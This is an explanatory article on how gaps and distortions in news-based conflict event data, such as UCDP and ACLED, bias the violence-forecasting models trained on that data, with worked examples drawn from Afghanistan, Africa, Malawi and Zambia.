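# Reporting bias in conflict event data and its effect on learned risk models

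## How violence becomes data that a model can learn from

Conflict event data are records of individual violent or political incidents, such as clashes, bombings, massacres and, in some collections, protests. Each record gives the date, place, actors and often the number of people killed. Political scientists have compiled these records since the 1970s, mostly from newspapers and news wires, because news is easy and cheap to collect. Researchers and governments now also train statistical models on the records and publish regular forecasts of violence for countries or smaller areas. These forecasting systems are called early-warning systems.

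The records leave out some of the violence that happens, and how much they leave out differs from place to place. *Actual violence* is what happened, and *recorded violence* is the part of it that a dataset contains. *Reporting bias* is the error that results when the gap between them varies systematically with place, time, actor or severity, or when the recorded details are systematically wrong. Forecasting models learn from recorded violence, but the people who read the forecasts mostly want to know about actual violence.

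### One attack, from the village to the table

Take an invented case. On the night of 30 January gunmen enter a village, burn the houses and kill nine people.

An attack can enter a dataset only after someone reports it. A survivor walks to the district town and tells a nurse, who tells a reporter at the local radio station. On 5 February the station reports that unknown gunmen killed "several" people in a "recent" attack in the province. There may well be no further coverage. Miller, Kishi and colleagues (2022) point out in *An agenda for addressing bias in conflict data* that some rural violence surfaces only on the radio, in small local-language outlets or through local organisations. Collecting and translating such reports takes a large investment.

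The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group at Uppsala University in Sweden, finds reports of violence by searching the news archive Factiva every month for word stems such as "kill", "dead" and "massacre", according to Högbladh's *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (2026). Its staff then check local media, reports by non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and social media, mainly to settle doubtful cases. UCDP says it collects about 50,000 news reports a year. Its coders, who turn text into database fields, record some 10,000 to 12,000 events from these, since many reports cover the same incident and others don't meet UCDP's definition of an event.

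The coder must turn a vague sentence into exact values. Under UCDP's rules, "recent" means the three days before the report, so the coder dates the attack 2 to 4 February, which is in the wrong month. If the report names only the province, UCDP's coder enters the province's centre point. Coders at Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), an independent organisation that tracks political violence and protest worldwide, would enter a forest or border area if the report mentioned one, and otherwise the provincial capital. The two datasets can therefore record the same attack in different places, neither of them the village. ACLED records "several" dead as 3 or 10, depending on the context. Both projects attach precision codes to guesses like these, so users can drop the vaguest records. In *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets*, Demarest and Langer (2019) could not establish how often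 users do this.

The gunmen's unknown identity matters more than any of this. ACLED has a category for unidentified armed groups, so it includes the event. UCDP can leave an event out of its main dataset when nobody can tell which actor carried it out, or whether that actor was an organised group.

Suppose a news agency reports on 6 February that eleven people died in a raid near a town in the same province. The coder must decide whether this is the same attack. A mistake would either drop a real attack from the data or count one attack twice. UCDP excludes incidents when there is too little information to rule out double counting.

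Last, a modeller turns the events into numbers by adding up the deaths for each *grid cell* and month. A grid cell is the usual small unit, a square of about 55 by 55 km, and UCDP gives the cell's identifier with every event. For the invented attack, the village's cell gets a zero for January, and another cell gets a few deaths for February.

The *detection probability* is the chance that an event that happened ends up in a given dataset. Because the event has to survive every stage, it is a product:

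p = P(word gets out) × P(an outlet publishes it) × P(the team finds it) × P(the details meet the definition)

where each factor is the chance of passing that stage, given that the event passed the ones before. With illustrative values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, p comes to 0.29. Of ten such attacks the dataset would hold about three. A perfect search would only raise the figure to 0.32, because the losses lie mostly upstream of the dataset team. UCDP is frank about this: it can include only what somebody has reported publicly, and it calls the number of undocumented events impossible to know.

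### The datasets as they stand in 2026

Most forecasting work draws on a handful of datasets. People code the UCDP and ACLED data, with software helping to find and check material. Software codes GDELT (Global Data on Events, Location and Tone), ICEWS (the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System) and ICEWS's successor, POLECAT.

| Dataset | What one record is | What it takes to enter | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
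| UCDP GED | An incident of organised violence with deaths | One death, and 25 deaths in some calendar year for the conflict pair | Yearly |
| UCDP Candidate | The same, including unsettled cases | One death | Monthly |
| ACLED | A violent incident, a protest or another politically important development | No minimum of deaths | Weekly |
| GDELT | One action by one actor toward another | A matching news sentence | Every 15 minutes |
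| POLECAT | One action by one actor toward another | A matching news story | Weekly |

The 25-death rule in UCDP's Georeferenced Event Dataset (GED) applies separately to each *dyad*, a pair of opponents such as a government and one rebel group, and to each group that kills civilians. If two rebel groups clash with the same government and 20 people die in each group's clashes, neither dyad meets the threshold, even though 40 people have died. Once a dyad reaches 25 deaths in any year, GED includes all its events since 1989, even those from years below the threshold. The early attacks of a new group can therefore be missing from GED at first and appear a year or more later.

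UCDP's main sources are Reuters, Agence France-Presse, Associated Press, the Chinese agency Xinhua and BBC Monitoring, which translates local news. For some countries its coders also search in Spanish or Portuguese, or read French-language outlets. UCDP varies its sources, adding more where wire coverage looks thin, because it aims for a complete yearly list of conflicts. News agencies open and close offices, and BBC Monitoring was restructured in the early 2010s, so a fixed list would only reflect changes in the agencies' coverage. Varying the sources is reasonable for comparing wars but gives less assurance about a single cell in a single month, and Högbladh accordingly describes GED as a tool for comparison rather than the most complete picture of any one conflict at any one time.

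A yearly release is too slow for forecasting, so UCDP also publishes the Candidate data, which staff extract on the 20th of each month. Högbladh's *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook* (2026) drops the 25-death threshold and lets coders include events that do not yet meet the full definition, with a flag to mark doubts about the type of violence, the opponents, the deaths, the location or possible bias in the source. Some of these events never reach GED, and GED gains others that the Candidate data lacked, so a model that trains on GED and forecasts from the Candidate data uses two somewhat different records.

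ACLED has the broadest coverage of the human-coded projects. Its researchers record battles, explosions, violence against civilians, riots and peaceful protests, plus developments such as peace talks and arrests. They draw on established media, reports by institutions and NGOs, local partner organisations, and selected social-media accounts. In *Assessing Challenges*, a November 2025 talk, ACLED's head of data collection, Hart, said that the project uses more than 3,000 sources in more than 80 languages, but that funding cuts and crackdowns on independent reporting have made local sources scarcer or less reliable in some regions. According to ACLED's *Use & Access*, the project releases new data for Africa, Latin America and the Middle East on Mondays and for the rest of the world on Tuesdays, covering the week up to the previous Friday. Some users get a faster feed on Thursdays, and a few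 locations have daily data. Open accounts get only aggregated figures, while researchers get individual events after a delay.

Two ACLED notices from 2026 show how much recorded violence can change without any unusual change in actual violence. In May the organisation added one undisclosed source for Togo, with coverage back to May 2024. According to ACLED's *Data update* (2026) on Togo, this added 177 new events and 122 deaths, and the source accounts for about 67 percent of unique events in the country over that period. If those records are accurate, ACLED's detection probability for Togo had been about a third, at best. In Guatemala, according to ACLED's *Data update* (2026) on that country, a key source dropped out in October 2023, and ACLED did not fill the gap until May 2026, when two replacements added 563 new events and 505 deaths. In between, the data showed less violence in Guatemala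 than there was. ACLED keeps a public list of such breaks. According to one entry, there will be no data on gang violence in Colombia before January 2026.

The older programs for machine coding use dictionaries of actors and verbs to find sentences in which one actor does something to another. GDELT, which Kalev Leetaru and Philip Schrodt introduced in 2013, applies this method to a huge stream of online news, including articles machine-translated from dozens of languages. POLECAT came out of work for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group sponsored by the US government. According to the *POLECAT Documentation*, it replaces ICEWS's approach with a new machine-learning coder, which reads news in seven languages from more than a thousand sources and yields millions of events from 2018 onward. Newer projects use language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, to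 read the news. In *GENOME*, Dell'Orto and Kommandeur (2026) built such a system, partly to replace datasets that "have gone dark", and checked it against POLECAT.

These collections define an "event" differently from UCDP. One attack on a village might produce separate records for a threat, an assault, a retreat and a condemnation, where UCDP has a single row. Counts from GDELT and UCDP therefore do not measure the same quantity, regardless of the quality of either dataset.

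### Three kinds of error and where they enter

Miller and colleagues sort the errors in conflict data into three kinds. *Omission* is insufficient coverage of the types, places or periods of violence that a dataset sets out to cover. *Inflation* is the inclusion of duplicate reports or events that never happened. Their examples of inflation come from automated systems, which can record a film that "bombed" at the box office as an explosion, or the anniversary of a famous massacre as a new massacre. *Misrepresentation* covers propaganda, disinformation and partisan accounts of events that did take place. Three of the four co-authors work on ACLED or the Global Terrorism Database, which both rely on human researchers, so they have a stake in the comparison with automated systems. Still, Demarest and Langer also put duplication first among the open problems of automated coding.

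UCDP GED does not aim to count protests, so a protest missing from it is not an omission in this sense. When a model uses GED to measure unrest in general, though, the missing protests have much the same effect as omissions.

Demarest and Langer's Total Event Error framework, adapted from a scheme used in survey research, classifies these errors and identifies what can go wrong at each step of building a dataset. It separates *representation* error, where the dataset contains the wrong set of events, from *measurement* error, where it records the right event with the wrong details. Omission and inflation are representation errors, and misrepresentation is a measurement error. Either type can be systematic (*bias*) or random (*unreliability*).

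The choice of news sources comes first and has the largest effect on which events can enter the dataset. International media pass over many small incidents that local papers carry, and a paper's politics can shape its account. More events are lost in choosing reports from those sources, for instance through the search terms used, and a report may rest on one party's claim, such as a rebel commander's count of the soldiers his men killed. The coding rules come next. In the studies that Demarest and Langer collected, between 23 and 49 percent of events had no precise location, so the rule for filling in missing locations determines where a large share of the data appears on the map.

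Coders add substantial error of their own. In a study of protest in four Western European countries, pairs of coders working from the same newspapers both recorded only about 60 percent of the events, and a follow-up project reached about 70 percent. For United Nations reports on peacekeeping, the overlap was 18 to 41 percent. In tests against human coders, software found 80 to 97 percent of the relevant events, but only 23 to 58 percent of what it returned was relevant. These tests all date from before 2020, and language models have changed what software can do with a news report, but they cannot recover what the news left out.

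The last steps are to compare the data with non-media sources, such as police records or military logs, and to adjust it, for example by weighting. Both steps can also add error, because the outside sources have gaps and a weight estimated in one country may be wrong in another.

An error can also change type as the data is processed. In the invented village attack, the vague location is a measurement error in the event record. When a modeller sums the records by cell and month, that error becomes an omission in the village's cell and an inflated count in the cell at the province's centre.

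### Why a missing event looks like peace

A risk model learns from a table with one row per grid cell and month. Each row holds *features*, the numbers the model predicts from (recent deaths in the cell and its neighbours, population, distance to a border), and a *label*, the outcome it is trained to predict, such as the number of deaths some months later. Training adjusts the model to fit the labels of past rows, and scoring compares its forecasts with labels not used in training. The modeller counts deaths by adding up those in reported events, so a cell where every attack went unreported gets a zero, the same as a cell where nothing happened.

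Where violence is sparse, every attack in a month often goes unrecorded. If each attack has detection probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a month with n attacks has none recorded is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an illustrative p of 0.29, a month with one attack has a 71 percent chance of appearing peaceful in the data, and a month with five attacks has an 18 percent chance.

A count of zero violent events is more reliable for some countries than for others. UCDP argues that the uncertainty is confined to conflict zones, and that countries like Sweden and Norway truly have few or no violent events. That is surely right for Sweden, but the argument is less convincing for Eritrea or North Korea, where Miller and colleagues say state suppression of journalism leads to poor reporting.

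A zero can also mean that information is missing from a recorded event. When a report does not mention deaths, or mentions only "casualties", ACLED records 0 fatalities, the same value it gives an attack that everyone survived. UCDP requires at least one death, so it records no event.

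## Remote places and places without phone coverage

News of an attack gets out only if somebody sees the attack or its aftermath and can tell a reporter. This is easy in a city, but in a village a day's walk from the road, few people see the attack, they may have no phone signal, and the reporters are in the capital. News agencies keep small bureaus in war zones, so their staff talk to the witnesses they can reach and rely on army spokesmen or rebel statements for the rest. Editors are also less likely to run a story about a small attack if it happened far away.

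A rough calculation shows why small events suffer most. Suppose each witness gets word to a reporter with probability q, independently of the others. With w witnesses, the first factor in the detection probability is

P(word gets out) = 1 − (1 − q)ʷ

Suppose each witness to an attack independently has a 5 percent chance of getting word out. An attack seen by five people is then reported 23 percent of the time, and one seen by fifty people 92 percent of the time. If a new phone mast doubles each witness's chance to 10 percent, those figures rise to 41 percent and 99.5 percent. Reports of small attacks nearly double even though the number of attacks has not changed, while reports of large ones barely increase. Real witnesses are not independent (soldiers who seal off a village silence everybody in it), so the exact numbers mean little, but they illustrate why remoteness hides small events far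 more than large ones and why new phone coverage mostly reveals small ones.

### How far off the recorded location is

Checking media-based data for these gaps requires a record that does not depend on journalists, and one exists for Afghanistan. American and coalition troops logged incidents there in an internal database called Significant Activities (SIGACTS), with positions from GPS receivers, and WikiLeaks released more than 70,000 of the entries as the Afghan War Diary. Troops record only what they encounter, so the logs are selective too, but they include the locations of attacks on patrols in remote areas.

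Weidmann (2015), in *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data*, checked the details in news-based records against SIGACTS, the military database. Weidmann searched it for UCDP's events from 2008 and 2009. According to Weidmann's account on Good Authority, a political science website, this produced 1,077 matched pairs of deadly clashes between the Taliban and coalition forces.

Only about half of the news-based records were within 15 km of the logged position. About 80 percent were within 50 km, according to an extract on Seenthis, a French link-sharing site. An average Afghan district is roughly 50 km wide. The error grew with distance from densely populated areas. It was smaller for roadside bombs than for shootings. Weidmann attributes this difference to the number of observers, because people can approach the site of a bomb after it explodes but keep away from a gunfight.

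The death counts were better. The two sources agreed on the number of casualties in about half of the pairs, and where they differed, the news was about as likely to be too low as too high. These errors should tend to cancel in the total for a whole war, but the label for a single cell in a single month may depend entirely on one wrong count.

Weidmann's pairs provide no information about attacks that the news missed, since every pair contains a news report. They may also make the recorded locations look more accurate than they are, because a badly misplaced record is hard to match with its true counterpart. On the other hand, Weidmann received a preliminary version of the UCDP data that relied on news reports alone, and the finished dataset also draws on other sources.

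An error of 15 km sounds harmless next to a grid cell 55 km wide, but many events happen near the edge of a cell. If an event can fall anywhere in a cell of side L, and an error of length d can point in any direction, the chance that the recorded event ends up in a different cell is

(4dL − d²) / (πL²), for d no greater than L

An event misplaced by 15 km has a 32 percent chance of landing in the wrong 55 km grid cell, and one misplaced by 50 km has an 89 percent chance. At these rates, more than a quarter of the Afghan events go into the wrong cell, even if errors under 15 km are counted as zero, those between 15 and 50 km as 15 km, and larger ones as 50 km.

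When a report is vague about where an event happened, coders often assign it to a town or provincial capital, so location errors in real data systematically move events out of the countryside. ACLED also notes that Afghan sources often combine several incidents into one overview of a district or province, which can turn several remote attacks into one record at one point on the map.

### The limits of fine resolution

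Forecasters like small units because a warning about one district is more useful than a warning about a country. Weidmann (2013), in *The higher the better?*, tested how small the units can get before a news-based dataset and a military one stop agreeing. O'Loughlin and colleagues had reported in 2010 that ACLED and the War Diary matched well in Afghanistan, but they compared only monthly totals for the whole country and two-year totals for each province. Weidmann compared the same two sources over the same years, 2008 and 2009, using smaller areas and shorter periods.

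The test covered deadly clashes between insurgents and government or coalition troops, 2,568 in ACLED and 3,559 in the War Diary. For each place and period, Weidmann noted whether each source had at least one such clash.

| Unit of comparison | Number of units | Units with violence in the War Diary that also have it in ACLED | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Province and month | 816 | 85% | 0.68 |
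| District and week | 41,392 | about 27% | 0.29 |
| 20 km cell and three days | 546,507 | about 13% | 0.15 |

The 85 percent comes from Weidmann's counts (429 of 503 province-months), and the other two shares follow from the correlations and the totals. At the finest level, the two sources rarely agree, as one would expect from two incomplete lists with imprecise locations.

Imprecise locations could explain much of the last row. Weidmann doubts that they explain the middle row, because a news report that is vague about the village will usually still name the district. If that is right, a good part of the disagreement at district level comes from clashes that only one source has. Vague dates would add to the disagreement, since a clash that ACLED puts in the wrong week counts as two mismatches.

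The usual forecasting unit, a 55 km cell and a month, is somewhat larger than an average Afghan district and much longer than a week, so agreement at that scale should fall between the first two rows. Weidmann recommends that researchers rerun their analyses with a different source where one exists, and does not conclude that the finer data are useless. Most countries have no second source.

### Whether phones bring violence or the reporting of it

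The sharpest dispute about remote places began when Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, found that organised violence in Africa was more common in areas with mobile phone coverage. They compared coverage maps from the GSM Association, the phone companies' trade body, with UCDP events on the standard grid of 55 km cells. They argued that phones help armed groups organise because leaders can monitor members who would rather let others take the risks, and scattered units can time an attack together.

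They reached this result in three ways. The first compared cells with and without coverage, adjusting for other differences between them. The second predicted coverage from the quality of a country's telecoms regulation and the competitiveness of its markets, so that the result could not come from violence influencing where masts were built. The third followed the same cells over three years, which removes the effects of anything about a cell that stays fixed, such as its terrain.

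These are sensible defences against confounding and reverse causation. None of them protects against reporting bias, because a phone that helps a rebel coordinate an ambush also helps a villager call a journalist, however the mast came to be there. The change in recorded violence is a product:

recorded ratio = actual ratio × (detection probability with phones ÷ detection probability without)

The same increase in detection probability raises recorded violence by a larger percentage where reporting was poor to begin with. If actual violence stays the same and phones raise the detection probability from 0.50 to 0.57, recorded violence rises by 14 percent, but an increase from 0.20 to 0.27 raises it by 35 percent.

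Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested this in Afghanistan. The military data contain nearly all insurgent attacks, and Weidmann checked which of them had appeared in the international news. Phone coverage predicted which attacks were reported, and the relationship held across different versions of the model. Weidmann then estimated the effect of phone coverage on violence twice, once with only the attacks that reached the news and once with all the attacks in the military data. The news-based estimate showed more violence where there was phone coverage, while the military-based estimate, as Weidmann summarises it, showed no effect.

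This is the strongest evidence in the dispute. Both estimates cover the same places, years and phone network, so the difference between them must come from which attacks the news picked up. But coverage could also affect what the troops log. Phones let informants call in tips, and if tips led troops to record more attacks in covered areas, the military data would overstate violence there too. In that case the true effect would be below zero, which would further weaken the idea that phones fuel violence.

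Two other studies find that phones reduce insurgent violence. Shapiro and Weidmann's *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* found this in Iraq between 2004 and 2009, both across districts and around specific areas of coverage. *Mobile phone access and insurgent violence* modelled how radio waves spread over the terrain in Afghanistan, and found that cells with just enough signal were two percentage points less likely to have any attack. The drop was larger where civilians were more likely to notice what insurgents were doing, which suggests that tips to the security forces caused it.

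Pierskalla and Hollenbach knew of the Iraqi result in 2013 but doubted that it would carry over to Africa, because governments there had less capacity to listen in on calls or act on tips. So phones might really raise violence in one place and lower it in another. Weidmann's Afghan result shows that news-based data can produce a positive effect where none exists, but not that this happened in Africa, where there was no military record to compare the data with.

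#### The severity test

For Africa, Weidmann had to test for reporting bias indirectly. The test assumes that a massacre gets reported with or without phone coverage, while a single killing may not be reported without it. If coverage mainly improves reporting, its apparent effect should be large for small events and shrink as the death toll rises. Weidmann sorted one year's events by deaths and estimated the effect of coverage on only a block of the least deadly events, then repeated the estimate while moving the block up the list ten events at a time. The effect shrank as the events became deadlier, as expected under reporting bias.

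In their reply, *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017), Hollenbach and Pierskalla first objected to the sorting. UCDP publishes a best estimate and a high estimate of the deaths in each event, and in 2008 the best estimate put 161 African events at zero deaths and another 164 at one. Events with the same estimate can't be ranked against each other, so the order at the bottom of the list is arbitrary. In the *Supplementary Appendix* (2017), they broke these ties at random 250 times. The effect still shrank when they used the high estimate, but not when they used the best estimate.

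In the same test on the three-year data, the effect of phone coverage on whether a cell had any violence grew with severity, the opposite of what Weidmann's explanation predicts. When the outcome was the number of events, the effect did not change with severity.

Hollenbach and Pierskalla are right that a test is weak when its result depends on which column of death estimates is used to sort the events. But the data may still be biased even if the estimated effect of phone coverage stays flat or rises with the death toll. Large attacks in remote areas may also go unreported, which would leave no unbiased group of events for comparison. A falling effect would not prove bias either, since phones might make it easier to organise many small attacks while doing little for large ones. The death counts also come from the same reports, so a thinly reported killing of ten can be recorded as a killing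 of one.

Hollenbach and Pierskalla ran another indirect check. Reporters watch the capital closely, so if phones only improve reporting, their effect on recorded violence should be weaker near the capital and stronger far away. They found the opposite, but the estimate was too noisy to rely on. It missed the loosest usual threshold for statistical significance in one of the two models and only just met it in the other. They acknowledge that the prediction would reverse if phones improve reporting more in towns, where networks are more reliable and more people own phones.

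#### Simulating the missing events

Most usefully, they tested how much violence would have to be missing for the original result to disappear. They added invented events to cells that had neither coverage nor recorded violence, re-estimated the effect, and repeated this 1,000 times for each level of missing data. In one version they put the invented events in cells where the other variables predicted violence, and in another they placed them at random. The table gives the share of runs in which phone coverage still had a positive effect in the three-year data.

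| Events recorded in cells without coverage, as a share of the "real" total | Invented events placed where violence is likely | Invented events placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 85% | 97% | 89% |
| 80% | 93% | 79% |
| 75% | 86% | 66% |

In the models that compare cells at one point in time, the effect stayed positive in practically every run.

A figure of 75 percent in the first column means that the news caught three quarters of the attacks it would have caught in places without phones if phones had been present, not three quarters of all attacks there. Hollenbach and Pierskalla convert between these two shares using the size of the Afghan reporting gap, about seven percentage points. If reporters catch 50 percent of events without phones and 57 percent with them, the recorded share is 50/57, or 88 percent. If they catch 30 and 37 percent, it is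 81 percent. At 20 and 27 percent it would be 74 percent, just past the last row of the table.

So the simulation covers detection probabilities down to about 20 percent, provided the gap is no larger than in Afghanistan. Hollenbach and Pierskalla concede that bias could be a real threat to some of their models if African reporting were like Afghan reporting, but they think African reporting was better. This is hard to believe without evidence, because Afghanistan in 2008 was among the most heavily covered wars in the world. It had large numbers of foreign troops and the reporters who followed them, and much of the violence in Africa had neither. ACLED's recent revision for Togo implies that it had been recording about a third of events there at best, even with far more local sources than UCDP.

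The gap could also be wider than seven points. If phones raised the detection probability from 30 to 45 percent, the recorded share would be 67 percent, which is outside the range they simulated. Checking only that the estimate stays positive is also a weak test, because an effect can keep its sign and lose most of its size, and a forecaster who uses phone coverage as a feature would care about the size.

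Moderate under-reporting probably wouldn't change the direction of the African finding, but it probably would change its magnitude. Nobody can say how much of the estimated effect is real without a record of African violence that journalists had no part in.

### What internet access does to the details

UCDP codes how precisely it can date each event, from a specific day to a summary covering a longer period, so the effect of remoteness on reporting detail can be examined without an outside record. For Africa between 2008 and 2010, the estimated chance that UCDP knows the exact day is 77 percent for an event 10 km by road from the nearest internet connection and 73 percent for one 100 km away. The chance that an event appears only as part of a summary rises from about 6 to about 7 percent. These differences are small, but the relationship holds after adjusting for the severity of the event,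 local income, press freedom and distance to a city. Phone coverage has no detectable additional association with date precision once the model includes distance to the internet.

Events near large cities had slightly less precise dates than events farther out, though not in every version of the model, which complicates the assumption that towns are well covered and the countryside is not. Deadlier events also had less precise dates. One likely reason is that heavy fighting keeps reporters away and leaves them too many incidents to follow up. The severity test assumes that information is better for events with high death tolls, but a high death toll may help get an event into the dataset without much improving the details recorded about it.

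The sources behind the records changed much more than the dates did. In 1992 and 1993, when Africa had little internet access, governments, armies or rebel groups were the source for 68 percent of UCDP's African events, and eyewitnesses were the source for 16 percent. By 2008 to 2010, each group accounted for about 41 percent. Accounts from residents, community leaders and local journalists are concentrated near internet connections. Farther away, coders have little besides statements from the warring parties.

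The small effect on dates does not imply a small effect on reporting. The check covered only events that were already in UCDP's data and that UCDP could place within about 25 km, so it leaves out the villages where nobody got a call through. Precision could fall by only four points among the events in the sample even if a very large number of events never reached it.

### Violence without deaths

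Most of this evidence concerns killings, because most datasets and research do. In *Reporting of Non-Fatal Conflict Events*, Croicu and Eck point out that studies of how events get into datasets have concentrated on deaths, and they examine events in which nobody died.

When Weidmann limited the Afghan War Diary to deadly clashes so that it would resemble ACLED, only 3,559 of more than 70,000 entries remained. Some of the excluded entries were of other kinds, but many were attacks that killed nobody, and Weidmann notes that such incidents never reach the international news. *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest* (Shaver 2022) compares news-based datasets with administrative records from five countries and also lists non-deadly violence among the things those datasets under-report.

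UCDP's one-death minimum avoids the problem but excludes the threats, beatings and house burnings that often come before a killing. ACLED's count of such incidents may be a useful early sign of trouble in a district with good local reporting, but in a remote district it may mainly reflect whether a local radio station is still broadcasting.

### Election violence in Malawi and Zambia

Military logs exist for few countries, and they describe wars. For election violence, *Systematic Measurement Error in Election Violence Data* (von Borzyskowski and Wahman, 2019) uses a survey of domestic election monitors in Malawi and Zambia as its reference record. These monitors are local observers who watch campaigns and polling. The paper compares their answers with two news-based datasets, ACLED and the smaller Social Conflict Analysis Database (SCAD).

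In Malawi, monitors reported violence before the election in 42 of 192 constituencies. ACLED recorded violence in seven constituencies and SCAD in two, and ACLED missed 39 of the 42 that monitors reported. In Zambia, monitors reported violence before the election in 80 of 156 constituencies, and ACLED missed 63 of those 80. Campaign violence is mostly low-level, so misses like these are what we would expect from the witness calculation.

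The monitors also missed some violence. Before the Zambian election, ACLED recorded violence in nine constituencies where monitors reported none. After the election, each source recorded violence in 14 constituencies, but only six were on both lists, so comparing the totals alone would hide the disagreement. *Seeing what Citizens Miss* (2026) argues that monitors still offer something that crowdsourced reports from citizens do not, but no single list of election violence looks complete.

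Summaries of von Borzyskowski and Wahman (2018) contradict each other about where the unreported violence was because the study's abstract changed. In the version the authors deposited in a university repository, under-reporting is concentrated in densely populated areas and in places where people expected violence. In the published abstract, it is concentrated in sparsely populated areas and outside the expected hotspots.

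The published version takes precedence, and its estimates mostly support it. In both countries, more densely populated constituencies were less likely before the election to have violence that monitors saw but ACLED lacked. In Zambia, this holds only when the sample excludes the capital, Lusaka, which reduces it from 156 constituencies to 142. With Lusaka included, the relationship disappears before the election and reverses after it, so that denser places have more missing violence. This may be why the two abstracts contradict each other, although von Borzyskowski and Wahman do not give a reason in either.

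The evidence for the claim about hotspots is weaker. In Malawi, constituencies with earlier election violence had less missing violence before the vote, but only five constituencies had such a history. In Zambia, the estimate is close to zero.

The estimates also don't separate good reporting from an absence of violence. A constituency counts as under-reported when monitors saw violence and the dataset has none, so a peaceful constituency and a well-reported violent one both score zero. A dense area could do well because less happened there. Von Borzyskowski and Wahman's other comparison helps with this. In ACLED, each step up their urbanisation scale multiplies the odds of violence by about 1.6. In the monitors' reports the figure is 1.2, which is too close to no relationship to count as a finding. A researcher with only ACLED would therefore conclude that election violence is an urban problem,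 which the monitors' data alone would not support. Both figures are uncertain enough that the gap between them could be due to chance.

### Whether the bias is always urban

Researchers often call this "urban bias", the over-representation of cities in records of violence. The term describes the countryside in poor countries reasonably well. In Afghanistan, recorded event locations are less accurate farther from populated areas, and news outlets are more likely to report attacks where there is phone coverage. In Malawi, and in Zambia outside Lusaka, the data miss a larger share of the violence in thinly populated constituencies.

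This pattern does not hold everywhere. Lusaka is the clearest exception, and the slightly vaguer dates near large African cities are further evidence against it. One possible explanation is that a capital has more small incidents than its reporters have room to cover, so a scuffle between party supporters that would be news in a provincial town goes unreported in the city. Expectations may also matter, since reporters travel to where they expect trouble.

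The evidence suggests that conflict event data are biased toward places where witnesses can reach an interested reporter, and population density is only a rough proxy for that. Scaling up recorded violence with distance from the nearest city would help in rural Malawi, but it would not account for the unrecorded violence in Lusaka. It would also make the capital look even safer relative to the countryside than it does in the raw data.

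## Governments, armed groups and information blackouts

Governments and armed groups deliberately hide violence by censoring newspapers, keeping reporters out, publishing false casualty figures and cutting phone networks. This is harder for a forecaster to handle than underreporting caused by remoteness, because a commander can stop the reporting in the same week that the killing starts, whereas a place's remoteness changes little over time.

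Suppose a province has 10 attacks in one month and a dataset records half of them. The next month an army moves in, carries out 40 attacks and closes the province to reporters, and the dataset records only one attack in ten. Recorded attacks fall from five to four while actual attacks quadruple. Adjusting for the fixed features of a place cannot correct this error, because the reporting rate changed from one month to the next.

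### What the press reports under different governments

Davenport and Ball (2002) compared newspapers, human rights groups and interviews as sources on killings by the Guatemalan state, and each gave a different picture. According to *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024), the differences depended on the observer's goals, the kind of event, and political conditions at the time, including the type of regime and the number of human rights organisations active in the country. The number of organisations makes trends hard to interpret, because if the state drives human rights groups out, their count of killings falls, quite possibly while the killings increase. Price and colleagues (2015) describe a related problem in Syria, where human rights groups worked mostly in areas that one side controlled and so documented violence more completely there.

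Foreign newspapers can be slanted too. Baum and Zhukov (2015) compared data on individual incidents in the Libyan revolution with international newspaper coverage. Newspapers in non-democracies under-reported protests and other nonviolent action by the regime's opponents, ignored government atrocities and over-reported rebel ones. Newspapers in democracies did the opposite.

In a hypothetical war, the government and the rebels each carry out 40 attacks. Newspapers in democracies report 60 percent of the government's attacks and 30 percent of the rebels', and newspapers elsewhere report the reverse. A coder who reads only the first group records 24 government attacks and 12 rebel ones, and a coder who reads only the second records 12 and 24. A coder who reads both records about 29 of each, if the two groups choose their stories independently. Mixing sources therefore helps, and UCDP does it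 when it reads the Chinese agency Xinhua alongside Reuters, but the counts come out equal here only because the hypothetical biases mirror each other exactly. If one group of reporters has to leave halfway through the war, the side that the remaining reporters cover more will suddenly look like the main aggressor.

It is unclear how far the Libyan pattern applies to other conflicts. NATO countries were bombing the Libyan government's forces in 2011, so their newspapers' slant may have reflected their countries' side in the war more than a general habit of democracies. Newspapers within a single town can also be slanted. Ariyanto and colleagues (2008) found that both Christian and Muslim newspapers in Ambon, Indonesia, were more likely to name members of the other religion as the perpetrators of violence. A coder who relies on one of those papers may record the wrong actor even when the date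 and place are correct.

Drakos and Gofas (2006) related the chance that a terrorist attack gets reported to a country's political regime and press freedom, using incidents from 1985 to 1999. In Vesco and colleagues' summary, highly democratic countries tend to over-report terrorism and autocracies largely under-report it. If a democracy and an autocracy each suffer 100 attacks, and the press reports 90 in the first and 30 in the second, a model trained on the counts will estimate three times the risk for the democracy. The counts would look the same if the democracy really had three times as many attacks, and nobody has a list of the unreported attacks to check against. Regime type and press freedom are also so closely correlated that it is hard to tell which of them matters.

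### When a government admits to killing civilians

Governments sometimes acknowledge that their forces killed civilians, although doing so can reduce their public support. In *Strategic Reporting*, Gibilisco and Steinberg explain why with a formal model in which the government's disclosures, an NGO's investigations and public support depend on one another.

A much simpler version shows the main idea. Let K be the support a government loses when the public learns of a killing, L the extra support it loses if the public also learns that the government hid it, and r the chance that an NGO uncovers a hidden killing. Admitting the killing costs K for certain. Staying silent costs K + L with probability r, and nothing otherwise. The government does better by admitting the killing when

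K < r(K + L), which is the same as K < rL / (1 − r)

Suppose a government that hides a killing has a 0.4 chance (r) of being exposed, and exposure would lower its support by 15 points (L) more than admitting the killing would. The government then admits any killing whose admission would lower its support by less than 10 points, and hides the rest. If NGOs get better access and r rises to 0.6, the limit rises to 22.5 points.

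The government therefore admits the killings that the public minds least. A researcher who uses government data to measure how much killings damage its support will underestimate the effect, because the government concealed the killings that would have damaged its support most. Gibilisco and Steinberg call this strategic attenuation bias.

In one model, government records fall further behind NGO records as investigations become more expensive. In the same model, governments under-report more when NGOs do, so agreement between a government list and an NGO list is weak evidence that either is complete. This also matters for methods that estimate deaths missing from every list.

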